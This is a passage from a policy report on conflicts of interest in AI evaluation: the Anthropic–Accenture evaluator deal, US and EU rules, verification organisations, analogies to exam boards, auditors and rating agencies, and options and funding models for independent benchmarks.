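Disclosure doesn't help much either, since every evaluator that needs a developer's permission hopes to be given access. A law that required developers to give access, or let someone else choose the evaluator, would reduce developers' influence over evaluators.

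### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, the date of the Forum's open letter, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc reports that Accenture will try to make Anthropic's newest models misbehave, assess whether they pursue the goals Anthropic intended, and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

Anthropic says it is paying for the work because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. Anthropic could still have reduced the conflict of interest by asking an outside body to choose the evaluator and hold the money.

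Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The agreement is therefore hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies.

Anthropic defines independence differently. In October, it wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets the financial conditions, because a billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, well under 1% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. Its operational independence is less clear, because its programmers may have come to rely on Claude Code.

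Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which gives it some protection that a small nonprofit lacks. But its consultants earn money by helping other companies adopt AI, and a damaging report on Claude could make that work harder to sell. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) joins others in questioning whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

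Stanciuc writes that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. AEF-1 had existed for nine months by then, so it is more accurate to say that none was binding.

### What the law requires

#### Illinois and other American states

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to undergo an independent audit of their catastrophic risk assessments every year from 2028. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier AI companies but doesn't name an authority to approve them.

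A vendor that earned most of its revenue from AI laboratories would have difficulty meeting the second requirement, but that requirement applies only to auditors. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because it scored badly on a vendor's test of dangerous skills. The auditor of that claim would have to be financially independent, but the vendor that wrote the test could be selling training data to the developer. A careful auditor would ask about this connection, but Kalkar and colleagues describe nothing in the law that specifically requires it.

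Other states have taken smaller steps:

- California's SB 813 (September 2026) lets an evaluator apply for an official designation if it can show expertise, independence and documented methods. No developer has to use a designated evaluator.
- California's AB 1405 (September 2026) requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.
- Connecticut's HB 5222 (May 2026) created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.
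- Virginia's HB 797 (April 2026) only commissioned a study.

Unlike the California designation, the Connecticut pilot gives companies a practical reason to volunteer. It also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient assessor, so the quality of the system will depend on which assessors the state approves and how closely it watches them.

There are also two federal proposals, neither of which was law by October 2026. A discussion draft from June 2026 would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the organisations that carry out twice-yearly audits of frontier models. It would protect these organisations from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct, and override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would also require assessments every six months, by organisations that the Department of Commerce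 has licensed.

For now, the federal government relies partly on companies' promises. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, a signatory.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate them using standardised methods. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply.

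Developers that do sign agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test their models for systemic risks, as well as running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't find one. To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect trade secrets.

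The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it means a shortage of evaluators can excuse a developer from outside testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on what qualifications and independence to expect of evaluators.

The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. The Act mentions access through a developer's ordinary interface and "further appropriate technical means". Draft rules, on which the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) commented in April, specify that this includes access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers it runs on, as well as any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission would then be in a much stronger position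 than a private evaluator, which usually has to negotiate for each of these.

Like the Illinois audits, the EU's rules put duties on developers. The rules do not require a company that writes a public benchmark to disclose its customers or to keep its test separate from its training data, even if a developer uses the benchmark in its official evaluation.

### Independent verification organisations

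Several of the American laws and bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Lawmakers have moved faster than the people working out how such bodies should operate, and Kalkar and colleagues try to fill in the details. Their proposed process has five steps:

1. Before testing, the IVO writes a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. It records any later changes and the reasons for them.
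2. A public oversight body checks whether the request for information is proportionate. If the company objects, it has to suggest an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator makes the final decision.
3. The IVO reports what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess. "Insufficient evidence" counts as a valid result.
4. The company can fix problems or dispute the findings. The IVO then tests the fixes, and a separate panel of experts reviews technical disputes.
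5. The company and the oversight body get the full report. The public gets a structured statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits.

Some of these steps would solve problems that AEF-1 leaves open. An arbitrator would stop a company from deciding on its own what to hide. Reporting "insufficient evidence" would give the company less reason to withhold information, because it couldn't pass by leaving gaps in the evidence.

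The written plan would be useful for benchmarks too, because a vendor that had fixed its test settings in advance couldn't quietly adjust them after a large customer got a bad score.

But the proposal wouldn't cover most benchmarks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that each finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, such as screening job applicants, and not to a whole model family or a different setting. A leaderboard instead uses one set of tasks to rank models for buyers with many different needs.

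They also criticise existing laws and bills for concentrating on catastrophes. Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most businesses have more ordinary questions, such as whether a model does legal work well enough to use. Commercial benchmarks are meant to answer these questions, so a regime designed around catastrophes would not cover those benchmarks.

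The proposal needs at least an oversight body, an arbitrator, an expert panel and an administrator for the money. That would be expensive and slow for evaluating a model that may be out of date in six months. Kalkar and colleagues admit that much of the necessary structure and knowledge doesn't exist yet. All four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which could benefit if governments adopted such a system.

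The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes putting one organisation in charge of accrediting and funding evaluators. This might be simpler, but it would give that organisation a lot of power over which evaluators survive.

### Official guidance on benchmarks

Government guidance comes closest to covering benchmark makers. NIST, which isn't a regulator, has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published best practices for evaluators. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now concentrates on the science of measurement.

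Nobody checks whether benchmark makers follow guidance of this kind, so although it can help an honest maker run a better test, it can't do much about a maker whose business benefits from a poor test.

NIST has also started to run its own tests. NIST (2026) describes a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment, with the same data, measures and scoring for everyone. NIST sells no training data, so the programme could provide independent audit tests for vendors' benchmarks. But the developers with the most inflated scores have the least reason to volunteer.

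### Which rules reach which role

General laws, such as those against deceptive advertising, apply to benchmark makers. But no rule written for AI evaluation stops the maker of a public benchmark from selling practice material for its own test or requires it to disclose who buys its training data.

| Rule | Status | Making a public benchmark | Testing a model for its developer | Auditing a developer's compliance |
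|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | Only if the maker adopts it | Yes | Only if the auditor adopts it |
| AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter | Voluntary | No | Embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | No | Only as part of an audit | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary designation | No | If the evaluator applies | If the evaluator applies |
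| California AB 1405 | Registration by 2029 | Only if the maker also works as an auditor | Only if the work counts as an audit | Yes |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Voluntary pilot | No | Approved organisations | Approved organisations |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | No | Yes | No general audit |
| NIST and international network guidance | Voluntary | As advice | As advice | No |

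## Which rules from exams, auditing and credit rating would suit benchmark makers, and who would pay?

Exam boards, auditors and credit rating agencies work under written rules about what else they may sell to the people they judge. Exam rules mostly let a company sell preparation, provided that the people who know the questions take no part in it. Auditors and rating agencies are banned from selling some services, because the companies they examine are also their customers. A benchmark maker that sells training data is in much the same position as an auditor. It could disclose its customers cheaply. A proper check on its scores would need an outside body to hold the questions, and somebody other than the vendor would have to pay for that.

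### Rules for exams

ISO/IEC 17024 is an international standard for organisations that certify people's professional skills. A new edition came out on 1 April 2026, according to European Accreditation (2026). The final draft, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), calls it "a threat to impartiality" when one company both trains and certifies people. The company may still do both if it meets five conditions:

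- It documents the threat and shows how it removes or reduces it.
- It keeps certification independent of training.
- It doesn't give the impression that using both services brings any advantage.
- It doesn't make its own course compulsory when an equivalent course exists.
- It doesn't let trainers examine their own trainees unless it can show how it controls the conflict.

Data vendors would struggle most to meet the condition about advantages. Mercor, for example, sells practice tasks for APEX-Agents and promotes them by publishing how much they raise a model's score on that benchmark.

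The rule on trainers was stricter in the 2012 edition, which ANSI (2012) adopted as an American standard. Trainers had to wait two years before examining someone they had taught, unless the company could show that a shorter gap was safe.

In the United States, the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) accredits certification programmes. A draft of the latest revision of NCCA's *Standards for the Accreditation of Certification Programs* (2021) allows a certifier to sell review courses and study materials. The certifier can't require candidates to buy them, describe them as the best or only way to prepare, or let buyers gain an unfair advantage. Anyone who has seen confidential questions can't write preparation materials or teach preparation courses for "a reasonable period" afterwards.

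The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from three American professional associations, give more general guidance. Under them, schools and other test users should prevent preparation that would make scores misleading, and a publisher that claims coaching has little effect on its test should document how much scores change with coaching. Neither standard stops a publisher from selling preparation. A benchmark maker could apply the coaching standard by measuring how much its own practice tasks raise models' scores and publishing that figure next to the leaderboard.

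Ofqual can fine England's exam boards for breaking its conditions. A board must take all reasonable steps to avoid using an assessor with a personal interest in the result. If it has to use one, someone else must check that assessor's work, under a condition that Ofqual published in 2018. Ofqual (2018) also decided to require boards to keep an up-to-date register of every conflict of interest, but let them choose whether to publish the names of people who work on their exams. Its definition of a conflict includes those that an outside observer would perceive, even if nobody has acted on them.

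Exam boards may still endorse textbooks, but Ofqual's *Section C*, the part of its rulebook on outside companies, requires the boards to publish their criteria. The guidance adds that boards should try to stop publishers from advertising "privileged examiner insight". Ofqual's *Additions to Recognition Conditions and Statutory Guidance* (2014) also advises boards to require senior examiners, by contract, to report any preparation materials they help to write.

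Ofqual requires people who have seen confidential papers to stay away from training events, and this rule also affects recordings. Under its policy, Pearson can show a recording of such a person only if it keeps a record that someone has checked the content.

### Rules for auditors and rating agencies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Act bars an accounting firm from selling eight named kinds of service to a public company it audits, including bookkeeping, asset valuation and the design of financial software. The firm may sell the client other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance, and the client must disclose the approval to investors. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the banned services could earn the firm more than the audit or compromise it.

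The ban only stops an accounting firm from designing software for a company it audits, so the firm can still design software for one company and audit another. A benchmark maker would find this rule hard to copy. If Mercor ranked only developers that bought nothing from it, its leaderboard would leave out most of the leading models.

Companies that certify other companies' management systems, such as their quality control procedures, face a broader ban. European Accreditation's *FAQ* cites a clause that bars the certifier and any entity it controls from offering consultancy on such systems.

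Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could take their business elsewhere if an agency refused to give the top grade, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. Under Rule 17g-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the issuer of a security can still pay for its rating, as long as the agency discloses the conflict and has procedures to manage it. But the rule bars an agency from issuing a rating at the request of a customer that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. It also bars an agency from rating a security after advising the issuer on how to structure it.

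The equivalent for a data vendor would be a ban on ranking a model's legal skills after helping its developer train them.

| Rules | What they forbid | What they permit with safeguards | What organisations must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17024 (final draft) | Suggesting that the certifier's own training gives an advantage | Training and certifying people in one company | A statement on impartiality |
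| NCCA (draft) | Preparation courses by people who have recently seen the questions | Optional review courses | An outline of the exam and its pass rates |
| *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* | No outright ban on selling preparation | Preparation that doesn't make scores misleading | Evidence on coaching, if the publisher claims it has little effect |
| Ofqual | Training events with people who have seen the confidential papers | Endorsed textbooks, and assessors with an interest if someone else checks their work | Criteria for endorsing textbooks |
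| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Eight kinds of service to audit clients | Other services, with the audit committee's approval | The services that the committee approved |
| SEC Rule 17g-5 | Ratings for customers worth 10% of revenue, or of securities the agency advised on | Payment by the issuer | The conflicts that the rule permits |

### Four options for benchmarks

#### A published statement of customers and sales

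Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" that declares potential conflicts, but they don't specify what it should contain. A useful statement would list every developer the benchmark maker ranks, the share of the maker's revenue from each, and any practice tasks each developer bought in the benchmark's field, with dates. It should also name any developer that owns shares in the maker.

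Customers may object that their orders reveal what they plan to build, as Meta's rivals feared when Meta invested in Scale AI. The maker could address this by publishing revenue in broad bands and listing purchases six months late. By then the developer would probably have released the model it was training.

Outsiders could use the dates to check whether, soon after a purchase, a laboratory's score jumped on the vendor's benchmark but not on other tests. The statement would cost almost nothing, since the vendor's accounts already contain the information. The AI Evaluator Forum could add it to AEF-1, its voluntary standard, or companies that republish benchmark results could demand it. But readers couldn't work out from the statement alone how many points to take off a customer's score.

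#### An internal wall

Bansal and Maini compare this option to the barriers that financial firms put between divisions with conflicting interests. A benchmark maker would use different employees and contractors for its tests and its training data, store the two separately, and make sure nobody on the testing side earned a bonus from data sales. It would also keep a register of every expert who had written for either side.

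An expert who had seen live test questions would need to stay away from training data in the same field for some time. A fixed period, such as ISO's old two-year period, would suit benchmarks badly because makers may replace a test much sooner. It would be simpler to end the restriction when the maker retires the questions.

Separating the people who write training answers from those who grade models would make leaks less likely and prevent the bias that Bansal and Maini simulated, which arises when the same people do both. But the two teams could still work from the same specification and would still report to the same chief executive. If a field has too few experts for two teams, the maker could use Ofqual's fallback and have someone with no stake check the grading.

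#### Outside custody and audit tests

In this option an outside body would take control of the live test:

1. Vendors write more tasks than the benchmark needs, and the outside body chooses which ones to use.
2. It checks the tasks for faults and compares them with the training data the vendors sell.
3. It runs every model under the same settings and publishes a log of all the runs.
4. Once a year it commissions an audit test of the same ability from experts who had nothing to do with the original.

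The body would publish the benchmark's design and keep its questions private, as Truong and colleagues propose. NIST already does something similar for face recognition.

A vendor would still know the tasks it had written. The body could reduce this problem by buying from several vendors, which would also let it check for bias. For example, a benchmark might contain 250 tasks from each of four vendors. A laboratory that buys training data from one vendor solves 60% of that vendor's tasks and 50% of the others. A laboratory that buys nothing from that vendor solves 50% of both. The first laboratory then has an unexplained advantage of 10 percentage points on its supplier's tasks. The standard error is about 5 points, so one comparison would only be suggestive, but the body could repeat it with other laboratories and in later years.

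Even if an outside body holds the test questions, they reach the developer's servers when the body tests a commercial model. The body would therefore have to keep replacing the questions, which is expensive.

#### Structural separation

The strictest rule would bar an organisation from both testing models and selling training for the test. A narrow version would resemble the Sarbanes-Oxley list of prohibited services. Under it, Mercor could keep APEX-Agents and most of its data business but couldn't sell practice tasks in law, consulting or banking. The boundary would be hard to draw because training in one profession can raise scores in another, as happened in medicine with Mercor's February model.

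Under the broad version of the rule, Mercor would have to stop either making benchmarks or selling training data. An independent benchmark company would then need another source of income. If developers paid it to test their models, they could shop around for a lenient tester, as banks once did with rating agencies.

A separation rule would also have to cover ownership. Even if Scale sold its data business, Meta would still own 49% of a company that ranks Meta's competitors.

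### Would these options have worked?

The table applies the four options to cases from exams and AI. "Revealed" means that outsiders would have learned about the problem or been able to measure it, but might not have been able to stop it.

| Case | Published statement | Internal wall | Outside custody and audit tests | Structural separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's reading passages in New York's exams | Missed | Missed | Revealed | Partly prevented |
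| Exam topics disclosed at a WJEC seminar | Missed | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Solutions in a textbook endorsed by OCR | Missed | Prevented | Revealed | Missed |
| Inflated scores on Kentucky's state test | Missed | Missed | Revealed | Missed |
| OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath and its access to the problems | Revealed | Missed | Prevented exclusive access | Missed |
| Private testing of many models on Arena | Missed | Missed | Revealed | Missed |
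| Mercor's practice tasks for APEX-Agents | Revealed | Missed | Revealed | Partly prevented |
| Faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro | Missed | Missed | Revealed | Missed |
| The Mercor breach | Missed | Missed | Partly prevented | Partly prevented |

*These are judgements about what would probably have happened if everyone had followed the rule.*

Outside custody does best in the table, but the comparison makes it look better than it is. It combines several safeguards, and the table covers only the case where the outside body is competent, honest and well funded. A careless outside body could lose the questions to hackers just as easily as a vendor could.

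Separation would not have addressed five of the nine problems. In Kentucky, the most instructive of these cases, the pressure came mainly from the state's rewards and punishments, not from the sale of practice books. If Mercor stopped selling practice tasks for APEX-Agents, another vendor could write its own based on the 480 published ones. Separation would remove one company's reason to encourage teaching to its test, but developers would still want high scores.

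The internal wall would have helped only when individuals used their knowledge of an exam in a seminar or textbook, which was a common problem in the English cases. Nobody has shown that it is common among benchmark makers, though this would be hard to find out without registers of experts.

A published disclosure would have helped in two cases, both involving AI. In most of the exam cases, everyone already knew that the company sold test preparation. AI vendors' sales to particular laboratories are much less visible, so disclosure would be more useful in AI than it was in schools.

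The cases aren't a fair sample, because each became known only when someone exposed it. They can show which problems a rule would cover, but not how often those problems occur. On this evidence, it is worth asking every vendor that runs a benchmark for a published statement and an internal wall, because both are cheap. Outside custody makes sense for the few benchmarks that many buyers or regulators rely on.

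### Where the comparison with exams fails

A data vendor may depend on a handful of laboratories whose models it tests, which puts it closer to the position of an auditor than to that of an English exam board. An exam board has thousands of schools as customers and can lose one that complains about its grades without much harm. The vendor's dependence is a reason to consider outright bans, which exam regulators have mostly avoided.

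The small number of customers also makes some of the auditors' and rating agencies' rules unworkable. About 91% of Mercor's revenue comes from makers of large AI models. To keep each of them below the limit of 10% of revenue in Rule 17g-5, Mercor would need at least ten such customers of almost equal size. There may not be ten laboratories that could each spend over $100 million a year with one vendor. The rule also covers only ratings that a customer has requested, and leaderboard rankings are usually unrequested.

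Rules that work for human candidates can be too weak for AI models. NCCA allows certifiers to publish sample questions and a practice exam, because a person who works through them still has to learn the subject. A model can train on thousands of practice tasks, and every user then gets a model with the same preparation. A developer can also keep the tasks to train its next model, so a waiting period for examiners doesn't prevent the use of material they have already sold.

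Experts are also harder to recruit for AI benchmarks than for exams. Exam boards can draw on a large teaching profession, and a teacher who helps to write an exam doesn't need a vendor's permission. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified AI evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading laboratories and their contractors. Vendors have also built the networks of doctors, lawyers and engineers who write professional tasks. Rules that excluded everyone with a connection to a vendor would leave an outside body with few people to hire.

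An exam board also needs recognition from the regulator, Ofqual, to award regulated qualifications, but anyone can publish a leaderboard. Until a law changes this, the pressure on benchmark makers to follow such rules has to come from people who use the scores.

### What does a good benchmark cost?

Heiner's estimate of $15 million for 1,000 programming tasks assumes that an engineer costs $500,000 a year. With a working year of about 2,000 hours, the calculation is:

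- 1,000 tasks × 60 hours = 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work
- 30 years × $500,000 = $15 million

That is $15,000 per task. The further $5 million a year would pay to replace about a third of the tasks. Writing and renewing the benchmark would cost $35 million over five years, excluding running costs.

An audit test can be smaller than the main benchmark because it only needs to show whether gains on that benchmark are roughly real. The table uses Heiner's cost per task and shows how precisely a benchmark measures a model that solves about half of its tasks.

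| Tasks | Cost to write | Cost to replace a third each year | Standard error of a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | 5.0 percentage points |
| 250 | $3.75 million | $1.25 million | 3.2 points |
| 500 | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | $15 million | $5 million | 1.6 points |

Halving the error requires four times as many tasks, so a body with $15 million might learn more from four audit tests of 250 tasks each, in different professions, than from one very precise test of programming.

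Checking benchmark tasks costs much less than writing them. At Heiner's rate of $250 an hour, the 404 hours that Scale AI's engineers spent repairing SWE-Bench Pro would have cost about $101,000, less than 1% of the price of his benchmark. So a lack of money isn't a good excuse for publishing unchecked tasks.

Ten audit tests of 250 tasks each would cost $37.5 million to write and $12.5 million a year to renew. A 1% charge on Mercor's sales, at their early 2026 rate, would raise about $12 million a year, almost enough to renew all ten.

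### Who could pay?

Every source of money gives someone a possible way to influence the tester.

| Who pays | Existing example | New conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropists | Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI | Donors may own shares in AI companies, or care about some risks more than others |
| Government | NIST's testing programmes | Officials may want their own country's companies to do well |
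| Developers, through a compulsory levy | Fees for the US auditing regulator | The tester's budget depends on the industry it tests |
| Developers, through voluntary membership | The International Accord on factory safety | Members can threaten to leave |
| Subscribers | Artificial Analysis | Subscribers may have invested in a model that the tester ranks |

#### Philanthropy and government

Philanthropists can act fastest, because they don't need a new law. Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant to Epoch AI in October 2026 was larger than the cost of writing Heiner's benchmark and renewing it once. But a donor who worries mainly about catastrophes may not want to pay for a better test of legal work, and a grant can end whenever the donor's priorities change.

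Government money would suit tests that benefit everyone but that nobody wants to buy, and it could cover only part of the cost. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review its research, so the carmakers that help fund a study don't judge its quality.

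#### A levy on developers

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, public companies pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects their auditors. The SEC oversees the board, and companies that refuse to pay face legal action. Drug companies also pay fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials.

Kalkar and colleagues want a similar levy for AI evaluation. A separate administrator would collect the money and choose and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in running the scheme. The fund could also buy audit tests for public benchmarks.

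A levy avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted credit ratings, because a developer can't withhold its fee or hire a more lenient evaluator. This probably makes it the best long-term source of money. But it would need legislation, and developers would lobby over the size of the fees and the evaluating body's deadlines.

#### Membership and subscriptions

Developers could also pool money voluntarily. Under the International Accord, clothing brands pay for safety programmes in garment factories, with fees on a sliding scale. A voluntary pool would be quicker than a levy, but a developer that got a poor score could stop paying.

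A trust would give a benchmark body some protection from its funders. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, through a trust that initially received $130 million to cover six years. Meta can't take the money back, but the board relies on the company for more when the money runs out. A benchmark body with a similar trust could publish unwelcome results for several years before it had to worry about the next payment.

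Subscribers seem the most natural group to pay for benchmarks, because a company choosing a model wants accurate scores. However, a subscriber that has already bought or invested in a model may prefer to see it ranked highly. Under Rule 17g-5, credit rating agencies must disclose the same kind of conflict. Subscriptions also work best when only subscribers can see the results, which limits the benchmark's value to everyone else.

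A mixture of these funding sources would be safer than any one of them. The 10% limit from Rule 17g-5 would be more practical for a testing body than for data vendors, because a testing body could seek many donors and subscribers. The limit needn't apply to a compulsory levy, since those who pay it can't threaten to stop.

### Would separation leave fewer and worse tests?

Data vendors can argue that separation would destroy the business that pays for difficult benchmarks. Few organisations would spend $15 million on a test and give the scores away, but a vendor can because the test brings in customers for its data and the vendor already has the experts. Heiner adds that cheaper methods don't work. He says low-paid workers produce poor tasks, and that AI can't write good ones because "you can't push the frontier forward from within the frontier". If vendors had to choose between benchmarks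 and training data, most would probably keep the data, which earns far more.

The exam regulator Ofqual has taken a similar argument seriously. It abandoned its ban on teacher seminars partly because schools needed support with new exams, and it let Pearson keep both its exam board and its textbooks.

The objection is strong against the broad version of separation but weaker against outside custody, under which vendors could still write tasks and be paid for them. Organisations such as Berkeley (Agents' Last Exam) and Epoch (FrontierMath) have also produced demanding tests without selling training data, though the conditions attached to OpenAI's funding damaged trust in FrontierMath.

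Some good tests might still go unbuilt. A vendor that couldn't sell practice tasks for its benchmark would have less reason to build one in a narrow field such as insurance law, and charities and governments might not fund one instead. A free test with a known conflict of interest can be more useful than no test, especially if an audit shows how far to trust it.

To find out how serious this problem is, an outside body could start with one profession and ask several vendors to write tasks for a fixed fee, on condition that they didn't sell practice material for the finished test. If good vendors accepted about $15,000 per task, separation would be affordable in that field. Refusals, or prices several times higher, would show how much of a benchmark's value comes from the training data it helps to sell.
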